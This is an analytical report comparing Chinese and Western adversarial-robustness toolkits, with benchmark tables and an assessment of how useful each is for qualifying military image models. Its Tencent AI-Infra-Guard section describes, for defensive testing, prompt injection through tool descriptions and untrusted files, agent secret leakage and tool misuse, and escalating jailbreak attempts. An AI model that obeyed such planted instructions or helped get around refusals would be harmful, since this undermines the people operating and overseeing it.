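|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1, 3, 9, 10, 11 | 60% | 60% | 6.8 |
| Model B | 5, 6, 7, 7, 30 | 100% | 20% | 11 |

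Model B is better at a budget of 4, and model A is better at a budget of 8. The average smallest change needed to fool each model favors B, but only because one image is very hard to attack. The smallest changes for all the images are enough to calculate accuracy at every budget, while accuracy at one budget isn't enough to calculate it at the others. Dong et al. (2020), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, found that the ranking of real models also varies with the attack settings, and recommended plotting accuracy over a range of budgets. A qualifying body needs only the accuracy at the attacker's budget if it knows what that is, and would otherwise learn more from the full curve.

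Both kinds of test can overstate robustness. If a search misses a smaller damaging change, the reported distance is too large, and a failed attack raises adversarial accuracy.

Perceptron's default measure of distance is mean squared error, the average of the squared changes over all pixel values. On a scale from 0 to 1, shifting every value by 8/255 gives an error of about 0.001. Turning two black pixels white in a 224 × 224 color image gives about 0.00004, 25 times less, although those two pixels have changed as much as possible. A Perceptron distance therefore can't be compared with a score at 8/255 unless the tester selects the l∞ measure, which Perceptron also offers.

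In one example from Perceptron Robustness Benchmark, changing two pixels changes the answer of VGG11, an older image classifier, but that answer was already wrong before the attack. Like most of the other examples, this one treats the model's own first prediction as the correct label, so it measures whether the answer is stable, not whether it is right. A tester should supply the true labels.

For brightness, rotation and shifts, Perceptron can also provide a verified bound, a range within which the model's answer on an image is guaranteed not to change. This appears to work because pixel values are whole numbers, so gradually brightening an image produces a limited number of different images, and the program can check them all. Within its range, a verified bound is stronger evidence of robustness than any failed attack. But it covers only one kind of change to one image, so the model could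 still fail when an image is both darker and slightly rotated.

Perceptron also lets the tester define what counts as failure, which is useful for object detectors. In one example, failure means that the detector YOLOv3 no longer finds a car in a photograph. The same definition would suit a system that finds vehicles in drone footage.

Perceptron Robustness Benchmark looks unfinished. Its introduction lists support for PaddlePaddle, Baidu's own framework, as still in progress. The published results, on its *Leaderboard* page, are two plots, one for salt-and-pepper noise and one for rotation, with more promised. According to the *perceptron-benchmark* record on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the repository was created in May 2019 and last updated in August 2022.

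### Attacks on commercial image services

Goodman and colleagues present attacks on commercial cloud services as a feature that sets AdvBox apart from other libraries. They report no success rates in the AdvBox paper, but two Baidu researchers, Goodman and Wei, had measured some in a separate study, *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations* (2019). Goodman and Wei sent altered versions of 100 ImageNet photographs of cats to image classifiers run by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai, a US image recognition company. They counted an attack as successful if the service's top label was no longer "cat".

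The alterations needed no knowledge of the services' models. There were four types, each with four settings:

- Gaussian noise with a variance from 0.05 to 0.20
- salt-and-pepper noise on 1% to 4% of pixel values
- rotation by 45, 90, 135 or 180 degrees
- keeping only one color channel, or converting the image to gray

Goodman and Wei also tried their own attack, image fusion, which blends the photograph with a busy background image. Each new pixel value is α times the original value plus (1 − α) times the background value, where α is the original's share of the blend.

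| Service | Unaltered cats labeled correctly | Success of simple alterations | Success of image fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 99 of 100 | 54% | 98% |
| Google | 97 of 100 | 98% | 98% |
| Microsoft | 58 of 100 | 100% | 100% |
| Clarifai | 97 of 100 | 98% | 98% |

The 100% success rate against Microsoft's service overstates the effect of the attack, since the service mislabeled 42 of the 100 unaltered cat images. The stated definition of success is also broad enough to count a service that answered "mammal" as fooled. The figures for Google and Clarifai are more convincing, because both services labeled 97 of the unaltered images correctly. Goodman and Wei guess that Amazon did better against the simple alterations because it cleans up images before classifying them.

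The alterations are far larger than those in a standard robustness test. Goodman and Wei measure image quality by peak signal-to-noise ratio and give the usual range as 20 to 40 decibels, where higher is better. If their noise setting is the variance on a scale from 0 to 1, as they describe it, their mildest Gaussian noise gives 10 · log₁₀(1/0.05), or about 13 decibels, and their strongest gives about 7. They say a person can still recognize the cat when the original makes up only a fifth of a fused image, but they didn't test this on people.

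The study is therefore closer to a test of natural corruption than to a search for adversarial examples, although an attacker picks the corruption. Trying all 16 of Goodman and Wei's simple alterations takes 16 queries, whereas an earlier black-box attack they cite needed an average of 104,342 queries per success. The rates are from 2019, and the services may have changed since.

To test defenses, Goodman and Wei retrained VGG19, a larger relative of VGG11, to recognize four ImageNet classes: cat, goldfish, tench and white shark. For the defended version, they randomly rotated, flipped, cropped and grayed the training images and ran noise filters over them. Training on these images lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 99.5% to 98.5%. The defended version also filtered noise from its inputs.

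| Alteration | Accuracy without defense | Accuracy with defense |
|---|---|---|
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 50% | 95% |
| Gaussian noise | 60% | 80% |
| Rotation | 70% | 80% |
| Single color channel or gray | 40% | 80% |
| Image fusion | 25% | 40% |

Image fusion left the undefended model no better than chance, which is 25% with four classes, and the defense recovered little accuracy. The defenses did better against the other alterations, but the researchers had trained or tuned them for those same alterations, so a new kind of noise might lower accuracy again.

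Baidu researchers attacked cloud image classifiers again in *Transferability of Adversarial Examples to Attack Cloud-based Image Classifier Service* (2020). A transfer attack needs a public model similar to the target. Goodman and Wei had called this a weakness because few public models could recognize pornographic or violent images. A lack of similar public models would also hinder an outsider attacking a classified military model.

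### Faces, a T-shirt and deepfakes

The face recognition attack in AdvBox targets FaceNet, a model that turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers. Two photographs of the same person should give lists that are close together. Goodman and colleagues replaced the usual loss with the distance between two lists, so the gradient shows how to alter one person's photograph until its list is close to another person's. Their illustration shows a photograph of Bill Gates, one of Michael Jordan, and an altered photograph that FaceNet labels as Jordan. The attack uses FaceNet's gradients and edits the image file, so it doesn't show that someone could fool a face recognition camera in person.

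Baidu's team showed the T-shirt working in front of a smart camera at the DEF CON China security conference in 2019. The camera used an open-source object detector that draws a green box around each person. The AdvBox paper illustrates the effect with a sheet of black paper that stands in for part of the shirt. When the sheet covers either of two men next to each other, the detector finds only the other man.

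Goodman and colleagues write that their printed pattern is smaller than those in earlier work and holds up better when the fabric folds or the wearer turns. They give no detection rates to support either claim. To judge the claims, a tester would need to know how often the detector misses the wearer, as a share of video frames, at several distances and angles and in different light. The tester would also need the same figures for an ordinary shirt, because covering part of a person with anything can make detection harder. The demonstration shows that the team could fool one detector in one setting, but not whether the pattern works on a detector they hadn't used to design it, which is the case that matters for camouflage.

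The deepfake feature is a Python script for sending an image to a detection service that Baidu offered for free on its servers. The feature doesn't test robustness, and the user can't inspect the detector or measure its weaknesses with white-box attacks. A military user would also have to send its images to a company's computers, which makes the service unsuitable for sensitive material.

### The rest of the family, and PaddleSleeve

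Baidu's *Advbox Family* is a set of open-source tools. Besides the main toolbox, it includes AdvSDK, a lightweight kit for generating adversarial examples in PaddlePaddle; AdvDetect, a tool for finding adversarial examples in large amounts of data; and ODD (Object Detector Deception), which demonstrates attacks on object detectors.

Baidu later released PaddleSleeve, a separate security package for its PaddlePaddle framework. According to PaddlePaddle's security guidelines, it includes tests with adversarial examples, tests under simulated natural conditions, privacy tests using model inversion and membership inference, adversarial training, a tool for removing noise from inputs, and a training algorithm that protects privacy. The first two cover the same kinds of testing as AdvBox and Perceptron. MindArmour has the same two kinds of privacy test.

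PaddleSleeve therefore continues AdvBox's purpose, but the guidelines don't mention AdvBox, and it is unclear from them whether the new package reuses its code. Ecosyste.ms' *PaddleSleeve* lists the PaddlePaddle organization as the repository's owner and dates the repository to May 2021, with the latest update in June 2024. From 2021 on, a laboratory using PaddlePaddle could have chosen PaddleSleeve instead of AdvBox for robustness testing, so a search of Chinese military research for the name AdvBox alone could miss some use of Baidu's tools.

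## What Alibaba's and Tencent's security labs have released

Alibaba's EasyRobust trains image classifiers and measures how well they cope with altered images, as MindArmour and AdvBox do. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard tests deployed systems built around a language model, including the server software, the tools the model can call, and how reliably the model refuses harmful requests. The two hardly overlap. EasyRobust can measure a vehicle classifier's accuracy under attacks that change each pixel by up to 4/255, which AI-Infra-Guard has no test for, but finding a security hole in the server that runs the classifier requires AI-Infra-Guard.

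### EasyRobust and AutoAttack

EasyRobust is a PyTorch library. *EasyRobust* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes version 0.2.0, which came out in September 2022 according to Alibaba's *EasyRobust* package page. The paper's claims to state-of-the-art results therefore date from 2022. Four of the six researchers work at Alibaba, and the other two are at Zhejiang University and Tsinghua University.

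The library contains 27 training methods and model designs. Only five are meant to defend against adversarial attacks. The others help models handle unusual or degraded images that no attacker designed.

EasyRobust has only five attacks, compared with MindArmour's 21, but they are PGD and the four components of AutoAttack, which neither MindArmour nor AdvBox includes. Alibaba credits the attack code to the Robustness library from Mądry's laboratory and to Croce's AutoAttack. EasyRobust also uses the same 5,000 ImageNet test images as RobustBench. Reusing the code and images makes its scores easier to compare with published ones, since two versions of the same attack can give very different results.

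All the AutoAttack scores below are for ImageNet with an l∞ budget of 4/255. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which passes small filters over the image. ViT-B/16, XCiT-M12 and Swin-B are vision transformers, which split the image into patches and learn how the patches relate to each other.

| Network and training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.0% |
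| ResNet-50, fast training based on FGSM | 55.6% | 26.2% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training with Mądry's library | 64.0% | 35.0% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training with EasyRobust | 65.1% | 34.9% |
| ViT-B/16, adversarial training with EasyRobust | 70.6% | 43.0% |
| XCiT-M12, released by the developers of a method called LightAT | 74.0% | 45.2% |
| Swin-B, adversarial training with EasyRobust | 75.1% | 47.4% |

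The two adversarially trained ResNet-50 models score almost the same under attack, so EasyRobust reproduces an established result. Its best model, Swin-B, still fails on more than half the attacked images. Adversarial training lowers ResNet-50's accuracy on unaltered images by 11 points. Mao and colleagues note that Swin-B is nearly as accurate on these images as an ordinary ResNet-50, but Swin-B is a larger and newer network, so comparing the ResNet-50 models gives a better measure of the lost accuracy.

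With 5,000 images and an accuracy near 47%, the standard error is about 0.7 points, so small gaps in such a ranking mean little. Swin-B's 0.66-point lead over the smaller Swin-S could easily be chance.

EasyRobust also plots the classes a model predicts for variations of a single image. One axis follows the adversarial gradient, the other follows a random perpendicular direction, and each color marks a class. A fragile model stops predicting the correct class a short distance along the gradient axis, though it may remain correct far along the random one. The plot helps a developer understand one failure, but it shows only two of the many thousands of directions in which an image can change.

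### Images that no attacker altered

The rest of EasyRobust's benchmark uses seven versions of ImageNet with unusual images. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions to ImageNet images. ImageNet-R contains cartoons, graphics and video game images, and ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so an ordinary ResNet-50 scores 0.0% on it by design.

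Testers score models on ImageNet-C by mean corruption error (mCE), where lower is better. For each type of corruption, they divide the model's error rate by that of AlexNet, a network from 2012, and multiply by 100, then average the results across all types. If a model gets 45% of foggy images wrong and AlexNet gets 90% wrong, the model scores 50 on fog. An ordinary ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7.

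Some high scores reflect the model's training data. Two models in the benchmark reach 59.4% and 57.4% on Stylized-ImageNet, whose images have the texture of paintings, while every other model tested on it scores below 25%. Their developers had trained both on images restyled in the same way. An organization testing how models handle poor weather would have to make sure that developers hadn't trained on its test images.

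### Discrete adversarial training

Alibaba's main contribution of its own is discrete adversarial training (DAT), which Mao, Chen and colleagues (2022) developed in *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training* to avoid the loss of accuracy that adversarial training usually causes. They started from the observation that adversarial training often improves the accuracy of language models. They attribute this to text consisting of separate symbols, so that an adversarial text can resemble something people really write, such as a typing error, whereas an image with a tiny change to every pixel resembles nothing a camera would produce.

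Mao and colleagues therefore turn images into symbols with VQGAN, an image-generating network. Its encoder converts small areas of an image into vectors (lists of numbers). VQGAN replaces each vector with the closest entry in a fixed vocabulary, the codebook, and its decoder builds a new image from those entries. With the settings they used for their main ResNet-50 result, a 224 × 224 image becomes 784 entries from a codebook of 16,384.

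Writing Q for this whole process, x for the image and y for its label, one training step goes as follows:

1. VQGAN rebuilds the image: x̂ = Q(x).
2. The classifier computes the gradient of its loss on the rebuilt image, which gives the change δ = α · ∇L(x̂, y), with α = 0.1 by default.
3. The program adds δ to the original image.
4. VQGAN rebuilds the altered image, which gives the adversarial example Q(x + δ).
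5. The classifier trains on that example with the correct label.

The fourth step separates DAT from ordinary adversarial training. Suppose each area had a single number instead of a vector, and the codebook contained only 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. An area with the value 0.33 becomes 0.2, and it still does if δ moves the value to 0.34, so that change disappears. If δ moves it to 0.36, it becomes 0.5, and the decoder draws something visibly different. Training therefore concentrates on changes big enough to replace one visual element with another.

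In the second step, Mao and colleagues find how each pixel affects the loss by computing the gradient on the rebuilt image and applying it to the original, since the two look almost the same. Tracing the gradient back through VQGAN's decoder and encoder would more than triple the memory and computing time, and choosing the closest codebook entry has no useful gradient. The shortcut depends on how well VQGAN rebuilds images. When they replaced VQGAN with a less faithful network from OpenAI's DALL-E, accuracy on unaltered images fell by 1.3 points.

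DAT has no perturbation budget, since the decoder can change a pixel by any amount. But its examples look more natural than ordinary adversarial examples. Their FID, a standard measure of the distance between two sets of images, was 14.65 against real images, compared with 65.18 for ordinary ones (lower is closer).

The table shows the results for ViT-B/16. The last column comes from the model that Mao and colleagues later trained with EasyRobust.

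| Test set | Ordinary training | DAT, 2022 paper | DAT, EasyRobust |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 79.9% | 81.5% | 81.4% |
| ImageNet-A | 19.0% | 30.2% | 24.6% |
| ImageNet-R | 39.5% | 47.3% | 49.6% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 29.2% | 34.8% | 36.5% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 16.6% | 23.1% | 24.8% |
| ImageNet-C (mCE, lower is better) | 54.5 | 44.7 | 45.6 |

DAT improved every score, including accuracy on unaltered images. But the two DAT models differ by more than five points on ImageNet-A, so a single training run isn't enough to tell which of two similar methods is better. The best ImageNet-C result, an mCE of 31.4, came from ViT-Huge, a much larger network pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images. It scored 33.9 without DAT, so most of its advantage came from its size and pretraining.

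The evidence that DAT helps against attackers is weaker. It raised ViT-B/16's accuracy from 44.3% to 51.8% under FGSM, a weak one-step attack, and Mao and colleagues also plot gains under AutoAttack. But in their comparison of training methods, AdvProp, which uses adversarial examples to improve ordinary accuracy, reached 72.4% under FGSM, though it did worse than DAT on all the sets of unusual images. The EasyRobust benchmark lists the DAT model with the results for unusual images, not with the AutoAttack results. A developer worried about fog and sensor noise has good reason to try DAT, but one who expects an attacker is better served by ordinary adversarial training, tested at the attacker's budget.

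The 2022 paper also applies DAT to object detectors. YOLOv3's mean average precision, the usual score for detectors, rose from 18.4 to 20.6 on images with added corruption. VQGAN needs more computation as the number of pixels grows, so the experiments used images less than 512 pixels wide. Small vehicles in aerial photographs could vanish at that size.

EasyRobust supports only image classification. Mao and colleagues list detection and segmentation (labeling each pixel) as tasks for later versions. They also list ImageNet-Patch, a set of images with adversarial patches, as a benchmark they have yet to add. So, like MindArmour, EasyRobust has no test for a printed pattern on a vehicle.

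### AI-Infra-Guard and flaws in AI software

Tencent Zhuque Lab, a group within Tencent's Security Platform Department that has studied AI security since 2019, released AI-Infra-Guard. The toolkit tests systems that use a language model, especially agents, in which the model chooses actions and calls tools to carry them out. In *Securing the AI Agent*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) divide such a system into four layers and use a different method for each.

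| Layer | Example of a weakness | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Server software | Anyone on the network can use the model without a password | Fixed rules |
| Tools and skills | A tool secretly sends files to an outside server | A language model reads the code |
| Agent behavior | The agent reveals another customer's data | A language model holds conversations with the agent |
| The model itself | The model answers a request it should refuse | Many attempts, scored by another model |

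Only the first method works without a language model. The scanner sends requests to a network address and compares the replies with its fingerprint rules, which recognize a program by details such as its page title or icon. Once it has identified the program, it tries to find the version number and checks it against known vulnerabilities. A typical vulnerability rule might apply to every version below 0.8.0.

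Developers of AI software often number their versions irregularly, so the scanner converts the numbers to a common form, which can hide flaws. It treats 1.0.0rc1, a trial version released before 1.0.0, as 1.0.0 itself. If the developers fixed a flaw only in the final release, a rule for versions below 1.0.0 would miss it in the trial version. The scanner also treats "latest" as the highest possible version, so no such rule would flag an old installation with that label.

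If the scanner can't find a program's version number, it reports every known vulnerability for that program, which produces false alarms. Yang and colleagues therefore rank findings by the strength of the evidence. The strongest evidence is retrieved data that should be private, such as a configuration file with a password. A match on the version number is weaker, and a match on the program's name alone is weakest.

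The rule set that Yang and colleagues describe covers 75 programs with 1,443 vulnerability rules, 87 of which depend on the name alone. Cankurt (2026), in *AI-Infra-Guard*, reports 130 programs and 1,888 rules for the later version 4.5.0. Yang and colleagues caution that the counts describe scope, not effectiveness, and don't report how many real vulnerabilities the scanner finds or misses.

### Auditing tools and skills

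Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets a server describe its tools to a language model. The model reads these descriptions as trusted text, so an attacker can hide instructions in them. The tools can also contain ordinary programming flaws.

If the source code is available, AI-Infra-Guard has a language model study the project, look for flaws, and then review its own findings to remove false alarms. The model's instructions list ten kinds of flaw and when not to report each, because language models tend to report too much. If there is only a running server, the scanner calls the server's tools and judges their replies. It counts an attack as evidence only if the reply shows that the attack worked.

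The auditor reports only flaws that someone can exploit over a network, which suits a company worried about attacks from the internet. A military laboratory that also worried about attacks by its own staff would need a second audit for flaws that someone at the computer could exploit.

Because the auditor reads untrusted files, a file could contain instructions to ignore a problem. Tencent's team instructs the model to treat everything it reads as data and prevents it from opening files outside the project. These measures reduce the risk, but they depend partly on the model following its instructions, which is the behavior such an attack tries to change.

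Skills are packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. AI-Infra-Guard compares a skill's stated purpose with what its files would do, without running them, and labels the skill normal, suspicious or malicious. For example, a skill that translates text has no good reason to read a file of passwords, though one that manages settings may. The scanner also checks download addresses and files against Tencent's cloud records of known threats. A laboratory on a closed network would lose that check and have to run its own language model.

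Yang and colleagues measured detection performance only for this module. They ran it with nine language models on SkillTrustBench, a benchmark the lab also released. The table shows four of them. Recall is the share of malicious skills the scanner catches, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless skills it flags. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are correct. The last column gives the estimated precision if only 1% of skills were malicious.

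| Language model | F1 | Recall | False positive rate | Precision if 1% are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.985 | 99.7% | 6.6% | 13% |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.984 | 99.7% | 7.2% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.979 | 96.4% | 1.2% | 45% |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.957 | 99.0% | 18.7% | 5% |

The benchmark has 5,520 cases, but the published rates appear to come from far fewer. All nine models' results are consistent with a test of 390 malicious and 166 harmless skills. For instance, Claude Opus 4.6's recall equals 389 out of 390, and its false positive rate equals 11 out of 166. If that was the test, GLM 5.1 ranks second because of one extra false alarm.

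About 70% of the skills in such a test are malicious, so false alarms look rare. In a marketplace with 10,000 skills, 100 of them malicious, the scanner with Claude Opus 4.6 would catch nearly all 100 but would also flag about 656 harmless ones. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it would miss about four malicious skills and flag only 119 harmless ones. A user who has to check each alarm by hand might prefer Gemini 3.5 Flash, even though it ranks third.

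The lab built both the scanner and the benchmark, and it revises the scanner after errors, so an independent set of skills would give a fairer test.

### Testing agents over several turns

Some weaknesses appear only when someone talks to the agent, so AI-Infra-Guard sends messages as a user would and chooses each one based on the agent's replies. It first asks what the agent can do, to avoid testing tools the agent lacks. It then looks for four kinds of weakness: leaking secrets, misusing tools, following instructions hidden in a document, and ignoring limits on what a user may see or do. It starts with plain questions and becomes more forceful only when the agent refuses.

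Where possible, the tester uses evidence that needs no interpretation. To check whether an agent will fetch a web page it shouldn't, the tester puts a secret code on a page and asks the agent to open it. If the code appears in the reply, the agent fetched the page. Access to data is harder to judge because the tester has to know who is allowed to see what.

Each message costs money, so the tester stops looking for a weakness once it has found one case. Its report shows that the weakness exists but not how often it occurs. An agent that always leaks its instructions can get the same finding as one that rarely does. An agent with no findings has only withstood a limited number of messages, just as an image classifier may have survived only a weak attack.

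### Scoring resistance to jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. AI-Infra-Guard's jailbreak module extends DeepTeam, an open-source framework from the company Confident AI. One model prepares the attempts, the target model answers them, and a third model judges whether each answer is harmful. The attempts range from a single disguised request to a longer conversation that changes direction after a refusal. The module calculates an attack success rate, the share of attempts that worked, for each kind of harm and each method.

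This score is closely related to adversarial accuracy, since a model that resists 95% of attempts has an attack success rate of 5%. As with adversarial accuracy, a stronger method might have succeeded where these failed. But text has no equivalent of ε, such as a maximum change of 8/255, so a jailbreak score means little unless the report lists the methods and the number of attempts. An attacker with a 2% chance of success per attempt has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts.

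The judge is another source of error, because a model decides what counts as harmful, whereas an image test has a correct label for every picture. If the judge wrongly marked 5% of refusals as harmful, a target that refused everything would still have an attack success rate of 5%. A qualifying body would need people to check a sample of the judge's decisions. Its results would also vary slightly between runs for methods in which a model writes the attempts, while the fixed text transformations produce the same attempts every time.

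The module includes about 7,248 harmful requests in 16 sets. Two general sets contain 74% of the requests, so an overall score mostly reflects those two. The set on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons has only 116 requests. Yang and colleagues report no success rates for any model.

On the *A.I.G* page, Tencent thanks users at the AI company DeepSeek, Lenovo, the bank ICBC, China Telecom, and universities including Tsinghua and Zhejiang. The list shows that people at these organizations have tried the software, but not which module they used or whether the results affected any decision. Tencent also warns that the software has no login system and shouldn't run on a public network.

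### Earlier tools from the two companies

AI-Infra-Guard began as a scanner for AI server software. Ecosyste.ms dates the repository to December 2024 and describes it as a tool for assessing infrastructure. Tencent Zhuque Lab's *About Us* page lists two other products, a detector of AI-generated content and a catalogue of threats to AI systems. Neither attacks or benchmarks image classifiers, so AI-Infra-Guard doesn't appear to replace an earlier Tencent product for attacking image models. However, the page covers only one laboratory, and Tencent has other security teams, including Keen Lab.

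Alibaba's team had published attacks before EasyRobust. Ranjie Duan and Yuefeng Chen, two of the researchers behind DAT, had worked on AdvDrop (2021), which fools a model by removing information from an image instead of adding noise. In 2022, Alibaba included another of its attacks, designed to transfer from one model to another, among EasyRobust's examples. Both are single methods rather than general toolkits. Mao and colleagues compared EasyRobust with nine other libraries and benchmarks, none from Alibaba or Tencent, which suggests that neither company had released a well-known toolkit of this kind before, though a small or withdrawn one is possible.

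## How the four companies' tools followed the international libraries

Western researchers released the first libraries of adversarial attacks, CleverHans and Foolbox, in 2016 and 2017. Baidu released AdvBox in March 2018, a month before IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) came out. Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent released their toolkits between about 2020 and 2024.

| Toolkit | Developer | First release | Latest update as of late 2026 |
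|---|---|---|---|
| CleverHans | Nicolas Papernot, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues | 2016 | Version 4.0.0, 2021 |
| Foolbox | University of Tübingen | 2017 | Version 3.3.4, about 2024 |
| AdvBox | Baidu | March 2018 | Code change, February 2023 |
| ART | IBM | April 2018 | Version 1.20.1, July 2025; code change, December 2025 |
| MindArmour | Huawei | About 2020 | Version 2.0.0, late 2022 or early 2023 |
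| EasyRobust | Alibaba | February 2022 | Code change, June 2024 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Tencent | December 2024 | Version 4.6.0, August 2026 |

### Dates and upkeep

Some of these dates are estimates. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Foolbox Native* gives only the age of each Foolbox release, about four years for version 3.3.2 and about two for 3.3.4. Rauber, Zimmermann and colleagues (2022), in *bethgelab/foolbox*, published 3.3.2 on March 8, 2022, so 3.3.4 came out around 2024.

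MindSpore's *MindArmour Release Notes* are undated, but the age of the files in a public mirror suggests the first version is from about 2020. Version 2.0.0 can't be older than October 2022, because MindSpore's *Release Notes* list Pillow 9.3.0, an image library release from that month, as a requirement.

MindArmour stopped gaining new tests before its last release. Version 1.7.0 added the natural changes, such as blur and rotation. Versions 1.8.0 and 1.9.0 added only Chinese documentation, and 2.0.0 added a version check and newer supporting packages. The list of attacks has hardly grown, from 13 white-box and 7 black-box attacks in the first alpha version to 15 and 6 in the current one.

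AdvBox depended largely on one developer, whose account made 300 of the 351 changes in the repository that Goodman and colleagues maintain. The project has no numbered releases, and its last change was on February 15, 2023, according to pt-edge, an index of software projects. That change may have been minor, since an automated program that updates supporting packages submitted 36 of the project's 63 proposed changes. AdvBox still requires TensorFlow 1.10.1 and NumPy 1.14.5, both from 2018, so a laboratory would have to recreate an old software environment or update the code.

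Alibaba's last announced addition to EasyRobust, in April 2024, was a faster form of adversarial training. Ecosyste.ms recorded no code changes between June 30, 2024 and its check in 2025.

The three Chinese toolkits for image models have stalled, as have CleverHans and Foolbox. ART has remained more active. pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* lists about 28,000 downloads in a month, including those by automated test systems, and dates version 1.20.1 to July 7, 2025. OpenTrain's *adversarial robustness toolbox v1 0 0* dates the latest code change to December 12, 2025. Only AI-Infra-Guard, which tests language models and the systems around them, still gets frequent releases.

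### Borrowed code and shared algorithms

The claim that Chinese companies copied Western libraries is partly true of AdvBox, and Baidu acknowledges that its main component builds on Foolbox v1.

The structure of the two libraries fits that statement. Foolbox has separate modules for models, attacks, adversarial examples and criteria, which define what counts as success. AdvBox has classes for the first three and uses misclassification as its criterion. In both, the tester specifies image preprocessing as a number to subtract and a number to divide by. Seven of AdvBox's ten documented attacks were also in Foolbox's first release, including two unusual ones, the single pixel attack and local search.

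All six of AdvBox's defenses also appear in ART, which has many more. Baidu's team could have taken them from ART's code or from the research papers that both teams were reading. Comparing the source files could show which, since the overlap alone doesn't.

Baidu saved work by starting from Foolbox, but this left AdvBox with an old design. Foolbox's developers rewrote the library from scratch for version 3.0.0 in 2020, so later Foolbox code doesn't fit into AdvBox. In version 2.1.0, they had also fixed what they called a serious bug in the local search attack. Baidu's command-line tool runs local search by default, so a tester should check whether AdvBox has the same bug.

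EasyRobust also uses outside code and credits it, but the evidence that MindArmour borrowed code is weaker. MindArmour's README has no mention of another library as its base. Its white-box attacks get their gradients from MindSpore, so PyTorch or TensorFlow code would have to be translated to run there. Shared algorithms are weak evidence of copying, because FGSM is a one-line formula and any two correct versions will look alike.

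A more specific overlap is the pointwise attack, which Foolbox's laboratory devised and added to the library in 2018. MindArmour includes it, so Huawei's developers knew the work, but they may have written their own code for it. An error or an odd default setting that appears in both libraries would be stronger evidence of copying.

MindArmour also borrowed from Chinese research. Its metrics, including noise tolerance estimation, the rectify ratio and the sacrifice ratio, have the same names as those in DEEPSEC, a testing platform that Zhejiang University researchers published in 2019. Foolbox used Chinese research too. In 2018 it added the momentum iterative method, an attack that Yinpeng Dong and colleagues at Tsinghua University devised. The version 3 rewrite left out the attack until 3.3.4, according to release notes collected by Safety CLI, so for several years MindArmour had it and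 the current Foolbox did not.

The licences allow this reuse. Foolbox and ART use the MIT licence, and AdvBox and EasyRobust use Apache 2.0. Both licences let anyone copy and change the code, including for commercial products, if they keep the copyright notices. ART's developers have also borrowed code. According to NewReleases' *ART 1.19.2*, they had to replace one file because it came under the stricter AGPL licence, which requires anyone who distributes a program containing the code to publish the program's source on the same terms.

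### How long attacks took to arrive

An institution that relies on a toolkit can usually use a new attack only after the developers add it. The table gives the delay for four attacks.

| Attack | Paper | Western library | Chinese toolkit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 2015 | Foolbox, 2017 | AdvBox, between 2018 and 2020 |
| PGD | 2017 | Foolbox and ART, 2018 | AdvBox, by January 2020 |
| Auto-PGD | 2020 | The inventors' own code, 2020 | EasyRobust, 2022 |
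| Crescendo (for language models) | 2024 | PyRIT, 2024 | AI-Infra-Guard, April 2026 |

IBM Research's *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.3.0* announced ART's version of PGD in August 2018, about 14 months after Mądry and colleagues' paper. AdvBox added PGD at most about two years and seven months after that paper. The exact delay is unclear because AdvBox has no numbered releases and its code documentation omits PGD.

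Auto-PGD matters most for qualification because it is the core of AutoAttack. EasyRobust included it about two years after the paper was published. Huawei released most versions of MindArmour after the paper but never added Auto-PGD, and Baidu never added it to AdvBox. A laboratory that used only MindArmour or AdvBox in 2026 would be testing models with attacks from 2019.

The Chinese toolkits were not always slower to add attacks. MindArmour's second alpha version, released in about 2020, added an attack that combines momentum with random changes to the image at each step. Neither Foolbox's release notes nor ART's documentation lists that combination.

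### What each toolkit covers

Certified robustness, one of the categories below, means a mathematical guarantee that no change to the input within a stated limit alters the model's answer. One of ART's methods, randomized smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote. A larger majority extends the guarantee to larger changes.

| | Foolbox | ART | AdvBox | MindArmour | EasyRobust |
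|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on trained models | Yes | About 47 | 10 documented | 21 | 5 |
| Defenses | None of its own | Adversarial training, input cleaning, detectors | Six methods | Adversarial training, six detectors | 27 training methods and model designs |
| Poisoned training data | No | Attacks and defenses | Named, but not described | No | No |
| Privacy | No | Membership inference, model inversion and others | No | Membership inference, model inversion, differential privacy | No |
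| Object detection | No | Yes | Yes | Several attacks, including DeepFool | A test set, announced in 2023 |
| Certified robustness | No | Yes | For brightness, rotation and shifts only | No | No |
| Main frameworks | PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX | PyTorch, TensorFlow 2, Keras, scikit-learn and others | PaddlePaddle, PyTorch, TensorFlow, Keras, Caffe2, MXNet | MindSpore | PyTorch |

The figure for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) counts each attack in its documentation once, even if the attack has separate versions for different frameworks. Several of these attacks use printed patches or textures. ART can also vary an image's rotation, brightness and blur while it computes a pattern, so that the pattern keeps working when the camera moves or the light changes. These features fill a gap in physical attacks that makes MindArmour and EasyRobust hard to use for camouflaged vehicles.

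Two of the Chinese teams published comparisons, and each chose categories that favored its toolkit. Goodman and colleagues' table has ten rows. Four are for frameworks, including PaddlePaddle, and two are for attacks on cloud services and attacks in realistic settings, which they present as AdvBox's advantages over CleverHans, Foolbox, ART and DEEPSEC. The table has no row for poisoning, although ART had included a defense against it since August 2018. That defense groups training samples by how the network responds to them internally, so that manipulated samples stand out.

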